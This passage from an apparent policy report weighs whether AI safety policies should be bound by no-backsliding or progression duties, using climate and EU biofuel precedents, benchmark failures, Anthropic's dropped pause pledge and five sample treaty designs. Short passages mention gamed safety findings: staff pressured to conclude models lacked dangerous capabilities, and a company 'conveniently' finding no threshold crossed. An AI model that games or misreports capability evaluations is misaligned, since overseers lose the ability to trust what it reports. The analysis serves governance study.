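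The index would also miss some real changes described above. It gives the EU's AI Act full marks for legal force in August 2026, just after the delay, because the act is still binding law and none of the 25 criteria covers start dates. Reviewers would have to mark the secret American threshold "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. This avoids guessing, but it means a government can raise its score by hiding a weak item. A policy that scores 4, 4 and 1 on three public items averages 3, but if the government hides the weak item, the average rises to 4. The rules require reviewers to report how much they could score, so a careful reader would notice the gap.

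No one has yet scored a complete national policy with this method. Its designers caution that a small difference in scores means little until independent reviewers have shown that they agree on the scores.

### Measuring outcomes instead

A policy is meant to provide a level of protection, meaning the safety it secures in practice, so one could ignore the text and measure results. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that later studies compare policy scores with enforcement actions, compliance records, incidents, complaints and regulators' budgets.

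Incident counts are probably the most misleading measure of whether a policy is stronger than the last, though they are the obvious choice. A new duty to report incidents will raise the count even if AI systems become safer, and repealing the duty will lower it. More people also use more capable systems each year, so incidents could double under a policy that had made each use safer. And a model that causes harm in one country may come from a company in another, so the harm isn't counted against the policy of the company's country.

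The worst accidents are too rare for a reviewer to judge a policy by counting them. If a good policy halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of going five years without one is about 95% with the policy and 90% without it. A reviewer who saw five years without a catastrophe could therefore infer almost nothing about which policy the country had.

The steps between a policy's text and its final result are easier to observe than the result itself. A reviewer could check what share of covered models outside testers examined before release, how many serious faults they found, and how long the company took to fix them. For the American accord, the reviewer could check whether all six companies hired an auditor on time and whether any auditor reported a failure. These figures are a better measure of protection than a statute is, and they would reveal whether an institute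 had lost staff while its remit stayed the same. Companies can also manipulate them by hiring an undemanding auditor and reporting that they passed.

### How far such comparisons can work

The case for comparing AI policies is strongest when the aim is to catch retreats. A no-backsliding norm only requires detecting when a government removes a protection without replacing it, not ranking every policy. Comparing the six parts, unweighted, was enough to show such a removal in January 2025. Human rights bodies also lack a common unit for protection, and they judge whether it has fallen by making the state justify the change. Climate pledges are measured in tonnes, but comparing them also took judgment after Brazil and Mexico changed their baselines.

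A sceptic would answer that governments rarely retreat so openly. The EU's regulation, Britain's new remit and the American policies of 2026 all mixed gains with losses or left some of the relevant information unpublished. If people began to judge governments by the six parts, ministers would learn to add a minor duty whenever they removed a demanding one, which would be enough to avoid a verdict of "plainly weaker". The most important parts, thresholds and tests for dangerous capabilities, are also the easiest to hide because they are what security agencies most want to classify.

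The sceptic seems right about progression, which requires someone to show that each new policy goes further than the last. The objection to no-backsliding is weaker, because a government that adds a token duty to disguise a retreat still has to publish the part it weakened, and critics can ask about that part alone. How well this would work depends on whether reviewers who disagree about AI would agree on which parts had been weakened. That would be easy to test by giving several of them the 2023 order and the 2026 accord and comparing their answers before they talk to each other.

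## Whether a one-way rule would keep mistaken AI rules in place

Even if reviewers agreed that a government had weakened part of its AI policy, the government might have been right to do so because the old rule was a mistake. Under a no-backsliding norm, that correction could look like a breach.

### The argument from early ignorance

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can easily steer a new technology at first, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the dilemma to AI and quotes his phrase "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026)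 adds the "pacing problem", lawyers' term for the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology.

Early AI rules therefore rest on poor knowledge, and some of them will be wrong. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that governments often don't fix such mistakes promptly. American agencies face so many procedures and legal risks when they change a regulation that they tend not to try. Premature rules can also lock in early designs and protect established companies. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, add that once businesses have organised themselves around a statute, some want to keep it.

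A one-way rule would give governments another reason to keep an AI rule they had found to be mistaken. Dickinson and Frazier think American legislators are unlikely to write laws that adapt, partly because they would have to explain revisions that "might look like backtracking". Those legislators answer mainly to voters, but under a progression duty they would also have to answer to other governments, which could treat a revision as a broken commitment.

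The weakest step in the argument is the claim that mistaken AI rules last. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties before they took effect. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) argues that a protection's legal form determines how long it lasts, because statutes are slow to create but durable, while executive directives are quick to create but easy to revoke. Yet the EU's duties were in legislation and were still postponed. In support of the claim, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) finds that no current AI governance document meets its standard for stating when the document expires, so they all stay valid by default. AI rules seem to last until somebody powerful objects to them, and those objections are a poor guide to which rules are mistaken.

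Dickinson recommends passing few AI laws and letting courts apply general law on fraud, negligence and defective products. A country that followed this advice would have little AI-specific policy for a progression duty to protect.

In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser accept that early rules may be wrong but reject waiting, which they compare to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. They would rather legislate and expect to revise, though they concede that institutions usually prefer stability. They also describe how campaign groups defended "hard-won protections" against proposed changes to the EU's AI Act, while both sides seemed convinced that they were right. A no-backsliding norm would strengthen the campaigners' position whether or not the protections were good.

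### Rules that are too strict or aim at the wrong danger

Suppose a government requires six months of outside testing before a company releases a model, and later learns that two months of testing finds nearly all the same faults. Shortening the tests would be a sensible correction that saves four months, but it would slightly reduce protection, so a no-backsliding rule would forbid it even if reviewers measured protection perfectly.

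A strict rule can also create a different danger. Dickinson and Frazier cite a Californian rule on furniture flammability that in effect became a national standard. Manufacturers met it by using flame-retardant chemicals that may be toxic, and the harm to health became clear only later. Under a no-backsliding rule confined to fire safety, any relaxation of that standard would count as a retreat, even if it made people healthier overall.

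Other rules address the wrong danger. According to Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater risk of exploding boilers. A one-way rule would have let those authorities add boiler inspections, but it would also have made them keep a pointless speed limit that slowed trains.

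Legislators could make a similar mistake with AI by banning a technique. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by the legal scholar Maas, reports that he doubts the value of such bans because many techniques have both harmless and harmful uses or do not correspond to an identifiable harm. He prefers to focus on what systems can do. A country that had banned a technique and later took his advice would have to lift the ban. If reviewers compared only the texts of the two rules, they would record a retreat. If they compared levels of protection, as the EU–UK trade agreement does for labour law, the government could defend the switch by showing that its new rule covered the same danger.

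### AI tests that stopped working in 2026

A rule can also address the right danger but depend on a measure that fails. Compute thresholds and tests of what models can do both have this problem.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described SWE-bench as one of several tests the company used to track whether its models had reached a "medium" level of autonomy under its safety policy. Eighteen months later, the company stopped reporting scores on the Verified set, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Engineers had reviewed 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a specific function name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected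 working solutions. The leading models had also seen some of the problems or answers in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* likewise rates the test as flawed.

Suppose a law had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 85%. About 82 of the 500 problems were flawed, so a very capable model that solved all the rest would have scored about 84%, too low to trigger the safeguards. A less capable model that had memorised answers could have triggered them.

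OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. By July it had audited that test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. A government that had put the first test into law and followed OpenAI's advice would have needed to amend the law twice within a year.

Tests also stop being useful when models pass nearly all of them. In *The Memo*, the newsletter writer lifearchitect (2026) quotes the safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The model had "saturated most of our automated evaluations", so these could no longer help rule out a higher level of autonomy. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, notes that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On paper, replacing automated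 tests with a staff survey looks like a retreat. The company lost little by dropping tests that had stopped giving information, but it is not obvious that asking 16 employees to judge their employer's product is an improvement.

A reviewer could partly solve this problem by restating the old rule in the new measure, as suggested for Brazil's pledges. The reviewer would run the same models on both tests and check whether the new threshold covers the models that the old one covered. But if recent models have memorised the old test, the reviewer can only use older models, which may be a poor guide to future ones.

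| Error in the rule | Correction | If reviewers compare texts | If reviewers compare protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | Relax it | Backsliding | Backsliding, unless the excess protected nobody |
| Aimed at the wrong danger | Replace it | Backsliding | Allowed if the new rule protects as well |
| Tied to a failed measure | Change the measure | Often looks like backsliding | Allowed, but hard to prove |

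### The EU's biofuel target and the cap of 2015

The EU had to correct a climate target of this kind. In 2009 it required member states to get at least 10% of their transport energy from renewable sources by 2020. The European Commission (2012) expected biofuels to contribute significantly to this target and to a related one for cleaner fuels. But when farmers grow crops for fuel instead of food, other farmers may clear land elsewhere to replace the food. The European Union (2015) later acknowledged that clearing carbon-rich land in this way could cause large emissions, which the 2009 legislation did not require anyone to report.

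When governments and the European Parliament agreed the law, the campaign group Transport & Environment warned in *EU fails on biofuels’ impact on indirect land use change* that many biofuels would cause more greenhouse gas emissions than they saved. The law included a request for the Commission to review the problem, and the Commission proposed a correction in 2012. The institutions then discussed it for three years, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *EU Council approves new biofuel rules*.

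The resulting directive limited fuels from food crops to 7% of transport energy (DieselNet, *EU to cap the use of land-based biofuels at 7%*, 2015) but kept the 10% target (ETIP Bioenergy, *FQD and its amendments*). Member states had until September 2017 to put the cap into national law. By then, the Commission had proposed lowering the cap in stages to 3.8% by 2030, according to the Irish parliament's website (Oireachtas, 2017).

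As climate policy, the cap was not backsliding, because the 10% target was unchanged and the EU had removed one of the easier but less effective ways of meeting it. A company that made fuel from crops could fairly complain that the law now supported its product less, but a norm on climate ambition doesn't protect companies' sales.

The answer would have been less obvious if the EU had lowered the target itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that petrol causes 100 units of emissions, and that crop fuel supplying the same energy causes 50 units in the official accounts and another 60 from land clearing, which the accounts omit. Lowering the share of crop fuel from 10% to 7% would raise official emissions from 95 to 96.5 but reduce true emissions from 101 to 100.7. A reviewer who looked at the target or the official accounts would call this a retreat, although the climate would benefit.

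The case also shows that a mistake can last without any one-way rule. Voegele (2015), in *EU Agriculture and Fisheries Council adopts ILUC biofuel rules*, quotes the Council's aim of moving to better fuels "while protecting existing investments in the sector". The law itself, *Directive (EU) 2015/1513* (European Union, 2015), adds that advanced biofuels were scarce partly because they competed with established crop fuels for subsidies. This is the kind of lock-in that Dickinson fears. Crop-fuel producers slowed the correction without a ban on weakening, though such a ban would have given them another argument.

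### Pressure to loosen rules and harm that cannot be undone

People who favour a one-way rule can accept that governments will write some bad AI rules, but reply that governments also repeal good ones, and that commercial and geopolitical pressure makes this more likely. These pressures do not depend on whether a rule works. A company that releases a model first can win customers, and a government may fear falling behind a rival state. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that this race encourages companies to deploy systems prematurely. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that the Trump administration had apparently put significant pressure on the EU to loosen its rules, especially for large American companies.

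Some pressure favours keeping or tightening AI rules. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape rules in their own favour and use them to keep out smaller competitors, so these companies might welcome a ban on weakening those rules. Washington also moved back towards caution in June 2026. But most of the clear retreats so far, including the 2025 revocation and the EU's delay, eased the burden on developers.

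The other part of the reply is that a lapse in protection can do lasting harm. The Centre for Future Generations warns that a dangerous system could escape from a company by theft or accident, and cites the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model. Once people have copied a model, no government can recall every copy, so restoring a lapsed rule against leaks would not undo a leak that happened during the lapse. A testing duty that is too strict, by contrast, stops costing developers much once legislators relax it.

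Strict rules can also do permanent harm, so that contrast is a little too simple. If a testing duty delays a useful medical system by a year, some patients will die who would have lived. Supporters of the one-way rule therefore need the stronger claim that a lapse could cause much larger-scale harm, which is the part of the debate with the least evidence.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, weakened a safety commitment that no outside rule required it to keep. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safeguards could not keep up. Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24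 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because models could pass the quick tests of biological knowledge without anyone being able to show that the risk was high. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to introduce the strictest safeguards alone. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

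The ambiguous thresholds are a measure that stopped working, and the impossible safeguards could be a rule that was too strict. Politics and competition are the pressures that supporters of a one-way rule worry about. Both sides can therefore cite the case as support, and an outsider cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, sees it mainly as correcting design flaws. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy put enormous pressure on staff to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the opposite finding would have required a pause or slowdown. He also says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had expected people to treat later loosening as dishonourable. This supports the view that one-way norms lead to weaker opening commitments. But Karnofsky was defending his own decision and saying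 in hindsight what he would have done.

Some critics believed Anthropic had promised them more. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, point out that the pledge was always conditional, because a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. The company also kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. Compared part by part, the new policy therefore has weaker future duties but stronger reporting. Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably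 than they had at first, but they worry that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar policies, will use it as an excuse.

A one-way rule for Anthropic alone might not have produced a pause. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading company would slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy, so Anthropic would more likely have broken the rule openly or conveniently found that no threshold had been crossed. A rule that also bound competitors would not have made the thresholds any clearer, but it would have removed one of the company's main reasons for weakening its pledge. A shared rule might do the same for governments that fear falling behind each other.

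### Comparing the cost of the two mistakes

The value of a one-way rule depends on how much each kind of mistake costs and how long it lasts. Suppose a testing duty has a 50% chance of being useless, in which case it would cost developers $100 million a year. Legislators would normally repeal a useless duty after two years, but under a one-way rule they would take six. The four extra years would cost $400 million, or $200 million on average given the 50% chance that the duty is useless.

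Even if the duty is useful, a government might repeal it under pressure. Suppose the one-way rule cuts the chance of repeal from 20% to 10%, and that a repeal would last four years and cause harm worth 500 million dollars a year. The rule then prevents harm worth 200 million dollars on average, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

| Assumptions | Average cost of the one-way rule | Average saving |
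|---|---|---|
| As above | $200 million | $100 million |
| Each year of repeal also brings a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster | $200 million | $300 million |
| No disaster, but correcting a useless duty takes only one extra year | $50 million | $100 million |

The rule becomes worthwhile if a lapse might be disastrous, or if governments can correct mistakes quickly despite it. Nobody knows the real figures, and the second row depends almost entirely on a disputed probability of disaster.

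*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a textbook treatment in climate economics, finds that waiting can be best when scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly. Slow learning and a risk of fast, irreversible change favour early action. AI often looks more like the case for early action. For example, Anthropic reports that its studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish.

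Governments usually hear that a rule is too strict sooner than they hear that one is too lax. Companies know what a rule costs them and complain. They may exaggerate, though, and nobody can count the products that were never built. A government that repeals a useful protection may see no harm for years and conclude that the repeal was safe.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator facing a company that cannot undo its technology after scaling it up. People learn about the danger from larger deployments and from the passage of time, and a failure may hurt the company less than society. The policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the company may scale the technology in each period, which the regulator sets using the latest information. This cap can stay level or rise over time, so a one-way rule that treated every increase as weakening would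 freeze the technology at its first limit or lead the regulator to start with a loose one.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also find that their regulator never has a reason to abandon the policy later, so it needs no outside commitment. But the model has one regulator whose aims never change, whereas a one-way rule is meant to restrain a new government with different aims. Such a government could raise the cap for commercial reasons and claim it was acting on something it had learned.

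*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points to a further choice, since a rule that fixes either risk or timing leaves the other uncertain. If safety research goes more slowly than expected, a government that has promised to keep risk below a ceiling must accept delay, while one that has promised a date must accept more risk. The choice matters under a one-way rule because the government could not later weaken the promise it had made.

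Most of Dickinson and Frazier's examples are costs that legislators can stop by changing the law, such as environmental impact statements at 250,000 to 2 million dollars each. The strongest examples in favor of a one-way rule are leaks and disasters that no later law can reverse. This suggests limiting the rule to protections against irreversible harm. However, Anthropic's pledge was a protection of that kind, and the company found the pledge's thresholds too ambiguous to apply with confidence.

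## Forms a progression duty for AI policy could take

A one-way rule limited to irreversible harm would still need wording, exceptions and someone to apply it. Governments would have little to copy from, because no treaty or summit yet requires states to file AI safety pledges and renew them on a schedule.

### Who has proposed renewable commitments

The proposal closest to the Paris model comes from Palacio (2026), a former foreign minister of Spain, who called in *What AI Governance Demands* for a framework more flexible than a classic treaty. In the version reprinted by Pearls and Irritations as *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Palacio takes voluntary commitments, regular updates and mutual pressure from the Paris Agreement, and adds testing and verification from nuclear arms control because the leading AI states distrust each other. Shared elements such as incident reporting and independent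 testing would be "regularly reviewed and strengthened over time". Palacio thus expects the common rules to progress, but does not propose requiring each state's own commitment to go further than its last, or forbidding states to weaken their commitments.

Legal scholars have mostly proposed a framework convention, a treaty that starts with general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) favours a version that also contains detailed duties wherever states already agree. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) adds a safety protocol with four tiers of risk. States could regulate the safest systems as they liked. They would license riskier ones under common standards, allow still riskier ones only in a joint international laboratory, and ban the rest until they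 could be made safe. In both proposals the rules tighten when governments negotiate a new protocol, so neither depends on each state raising its own pledge.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is even further from the Paris model. It offers draft treaty text meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans, and a shared prohibition of that kind leaves little for each state to pledge.

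Existing commitments are looser. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention is the only binding AI treaty, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that it adds no duty aimed specifically at general-purpose models. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). That promise set one deadline for companies and was not part of a series of national pledges. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026, and that the instruments it set out were voluntary.

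The United Nations now has a regular meeting that could review national AI pledges if countries made any. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026 and meets again in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. But *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a non-negotiating forum with no new money from the UN's regular budget.

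One AI pledge has a repeating review, though it concerns AI's environmental footprint and not its safety. Governments and companies that endorse the Antalya AI Pledge, launched at the November 2026 climate conference, are invited to take stock every year until 2030. Its objectives "create no new obligations", according to The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026). Signatories can add commitments suited to their capabilities, according to WAM's *COP31's Antalya AI Pledge to tackle artificial intelligence's climate footprint* (2026). Only eleven governments had signed when the conference ended, and neither the United States nor China was among them (Discover Magazine's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI*, 2026). An undemanding pledge evidently doesn't guarantee that states will join, although this one was only days old and stays open for another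 year.

None of these proposals and pledges appears to include a progression duty for national AI safety policies, or even a no-backsliding rule.

### The case for and against carrying the norm over

The main argument for the Paris model, made in Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, is that states join more readily when they choose their own commitments. Governments already want this freedom over AI. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that, after an international meeting in November 2026, Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. A no-backsliding norm would let Japan keep its guidance and the EU its statute, while giving each some assurance that the other would not quietly weaken its policy.

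A progression norm could also correct a weakness of framework conventions. Villalobos and Maas point out that these treaties usually set a minimum and no maximum, but that some governments treat the minimum as all they need to do. If those governments had also agreed to make each pledge stronger than the last, critics could hold them to more than the minimum.

*Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* also gives two reasons for doubt: states can promise little because they expect no consequences, and they may avoid criticising others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. The second problem could be serious for AI, since the United States and the EU have both already weakened or postponed rules, so neither is well placed to accuse the other.

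Rivalry between the United States and China is a larger obstacle. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI industry when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that lasting cooperation may come only after a crisis. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for common safety standards, but the American, Chinese, British and French leaders were not among them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so they will sign the same text when it requires very little of them. A norm without them could still steady the policies of other states, but it would not cover the governments with the most influence over the leading developers.

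Climate-style pledge cycles may also be too slow for AI. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris what future AI summits must learn from climate change* describes how climate talks "limped along" from one conference to the next after Kyoto. Villalobos and Maas calculate that the Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after its parent convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after. If states had filed AI pledges in October 2023 and renewed them every five years, the American revocation, the two new American policies of 2026 and the EU's delay would all have fallen between deadlines. A fixed compute threshold could also lose much of its effect within one cycle as training methods improve.

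Treaty-making can be faster, however. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect four months after its parent convention. States could also review AI policies every year, or whenever something important happened. The 22 leaders asked UN members to consider an institution that would convene governments when AI systems cross set capability thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

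The objection about speed therefore applies strongly to a five-year filing schedule, but much less to a duty that applies whenever a government changes a rule. Frequent reviews also burden governments, however. Most parties missed the deadline for their 2025 climate pledges, and Camelli and de Mooij note that many states have no infrastructure for testing AI safety.

### Five designs

Governments could write the norm in at least five ways. The sample wording below is invented.

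| Design | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Standstill on listed duties | "Each party shall keep the duties it lists in the annex, and their start dates." |
| Duty to maintain the level of protection | "A party may replace a rule only with one that protects at least as well against the same danger." |
| Duty to explain | "A party shall publish its reasons 60 days before it removes, narrows or delays a safety rule." |
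| Duty to respond to a scientific review | "Within six months of each review, a party shall answer every finding relevant to its policy." |
| Common minimum | "Each party shall require outside testing of covered models before release, and may choose its own rules beyond that." |

A standstill is the easiest form to check, because anyone can compare the list with the law. The wording mentions start dates because a promise only to keep duties "in force" would not have covered the EU's high-risk rules, which had not begun to apply. The state writes its own list, so a cautious government can list two easy duties and leave out the demanding ones. A standstill also preserves mistakes, so it probably suits duties that are unlikely to become outdated, such as reporting serious incidents, better than rules that specify a number or a named test.

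The duty to maintain the level of protection lets a government correct a badly designed rule. The words "against the same danger" prevent it from offsetting weaker biological safeguards with a new ban on fake images. Often the evidence won't settle whether the new rule protects as well, and the outcome will then depend on who bears the burden of proof. Placing that burden on the government, as the UN's social rights committee does when a state cuts a benefit, would favour caution. "At least as well" would still forbid shortening testing from six months to two if the longer test caught a few more faults. Drafters could write "substantially as well", which would allow that change but leave more room for legal dispute.

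A duty to explain does not forbid any change, but it gives opponents time to organise and leaves a record that courts and later governments can use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the same point about companies that publish reports under the G7's voluntary Hiroshima framework. The sample wording lists removing, narrowing and delaying because a government required to explain only a "weakening" could deny that it had weakened anything, as the British technology secretary did when his institute's remit changed. Climate pledges show how thin such explanations can become. A stricter text would require the government to name the models or companies that the rule no longer covers, the alternatives it considered and the evidence it relied on.

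The duty to respond to a scientific review covers a failure that the other designs mostly miss. A government that leaves its compute threshold unchanged while developers learn to do more with less compute complies with a standstill, but its protection declines. A periodic review could identify this decline. The UN's 40-member Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first assessment on 1 July 2026 (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*), could provide such a review. However, a global assessment may not name individual countries, so governments could claim that a finding was meant for somebody else. The panel has also warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

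Under a common minimum, a government can try stricter rules and drop them if they fail, so it has no reason to start low. Cass-Beggs and colleagues' licensing tier would work roughly this way, with national licences under shared standards. Camelli and de Mooij suggest a less demanding minimum for documentation and disclosure. However, a state well above the minimum can weaken its rules a great deal without breaking its promise. Governments also have to agree on the minimum, and in the laboratory only a binding minimum raised contributions over the whole experiment.

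### Safety valves

An expiry date can apply either to a domestic rule or to the promise not to weaken it. If the rule expires, its protection ends unless legislators act in time. If only the promise expires, the rule stays in force and the government is free to correct it. In the earlier example, legislators would normally have repealed the useless testing duty after two years. A three-year promise would delay repeal by one year, at a cost of $100 million, compared with a four-year delay under an open-ended one-way rule. The promise would also stop protecting a useful duty after three years, so governments would need to renew the promise while they still agreed on it.

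Officials who have the power to amend technical thresholds can do so without reopening the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a precedent in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which left the details of inspections to separate arrangements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The power needs limits, because officials under pressure could raise a threshold until it covered nobody. The treaty could require them to publish which models each change would add or remove, and to get the parties' consent before raising a threshold more than tenfold.

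Governments may also need to suspend a rule in an emergency. Suppose a cyber-attack is spreading through hospitals and an unreleased model can find the flaw it exploits. A government might reasonably let the hospitals use the model before outside testers have finished. It could have to notify the other parties within three days, and the suspension could end automatically after 90 days unless new evidence supported an extension. Commercial competition and fear of a rival state should not count as emergencies, since governments can cite them at almost any time.

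Independent certification of equivalence would help most when a government replaces one kind of rule with another. Camelli and de Mooij propose templates for mutual recognition, under which countries accept each other's rules as good enough. A certifier could similarly judge whether one country's new rules are good enough to replace its old ones.

Suppose a country's compute threshold covers 20 models, and the country wants to switch to a rule that covers only models shown by a test to be dangerous. The certifier tests those 20 models and 30 smaller ones, and flags 12 of the large models and three of the small ones. Coverage falls from 20 models to 15, but the new rule includes three dangerous models that the threshold missed. The certifier would still have to examine the eight large models that dropped out, because a badly run test can fail to detect a capability.

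The two rules also apply at different times, because a developer can estimate computation before training begins but can test a model only once it exists. The certifier might therefore approve the change only if developers still had to give notice of large training runs.

The credibility of certification depends on who chooses and pays the certifier. A government could pick a friendly certifier, and a foreign or international body would need access to models that security agencies may want to keep secret. A panel chosen jointly by the parties would be more credible, but states that distrust each other would be slow to agree on its members.

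### The designs applied to three changes

The revocation in the table resembles the American change of January 2025, and the delay resembles the EU's change of July 2026. The replacement of a compute threshold is the invented case above. "Forbidden" means that other governments could treat the change as a breach, not that they could stop it. A government could also still withdraw from the agreement.

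| Design | Revoking an order after an election | Delaying a law's start date | Replacing a compute threshold with a capability test | Who decides | How a government could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill | Forbidden if the duties are listed | Forbidden if the date is listed | Forbidden if the threshold is listed, unless the amending power covers the switch | Other parties or a panel, by comparing texts | List few duties |
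| Level of protection | Forbidden unless an equivalent rule replaces it | Forbidden unless interim rules fill the gap | Allowed if the test protects as well | An independent certifier | Find a lenient certifier |
| Duty to explain | Allowed after notice | Allowed after notice | Allowed after notice if any model leaves the rule | The government | Give vague reasons |
| Duty to respond | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | The government, which must answer the next review | Answer in general terms |
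| Common minimum | Allowed if the minimum remains | Allowed if the minimum already applies | Allowed if the minimum's models stay covered | A joint body of the parties | Keep the minimum vague |

The revocation of Biden's order shows most clearly how the designs differ. No equivalent rule replaced the order at the time, so the duty to maintain protection would have forbidden its repeal. The duty to explain would only have postponed the repeal, from 20 January to about 21 March 2025. A duty to respond to the UN panel would have had no effect for more than seventeen months, because the panel had not yet published anything. Under a standstill, the result would have depended on whether Biden had listed the order's duties. An outgoing government has a reason to list as much as it can, which may then lead its successor to leave the agreement.

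The EU's delay is a harder case for the duty to maintain protection, because it reduced protection relative to the law's timetable but not relative to the rules in force that day. Drafters would have to specify which baseline counts. The EU's excuse, that the technical standards were incomplete, would not fit the emergency exception, because officials could see that the standards would be late. Legislators could instead link the date to the standards from the start, for instance by making the law's obligations apply six months after the standards are published, and no later than a fixed date. A standstill could then protect that formula without forcing companies to follow standards that didn't exist.

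For the compute threshold, a standstill gives the worst result, because it would forbid the change even if the certifier found the new test better. The amending power would help only if its text let officials change the kind of measure as well as the number. A common minimum could also forbid the change if governments wrote it as a quantity of computation. If they wrote it as a duty to test dangerous models, a country could change how it identifies them, but the parties would have to agree on what "dangerous" meant.

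Governments could combine the designs to close some of these gaps. A state that listed few duties in its standstill would still have to explain removing an unlisted one, and a state above the common minimum could not drop back to it without notice.

None of the sample wordings would apply to a government that kept its rules on paper but stopped enforcing them. The parties could therefore require yearly figures on how many models outside testers examined, how many serious faults they found and how many staff the regulator employed. A sharp fall in those figures could trigger the duty to explain, as a change in the law would.
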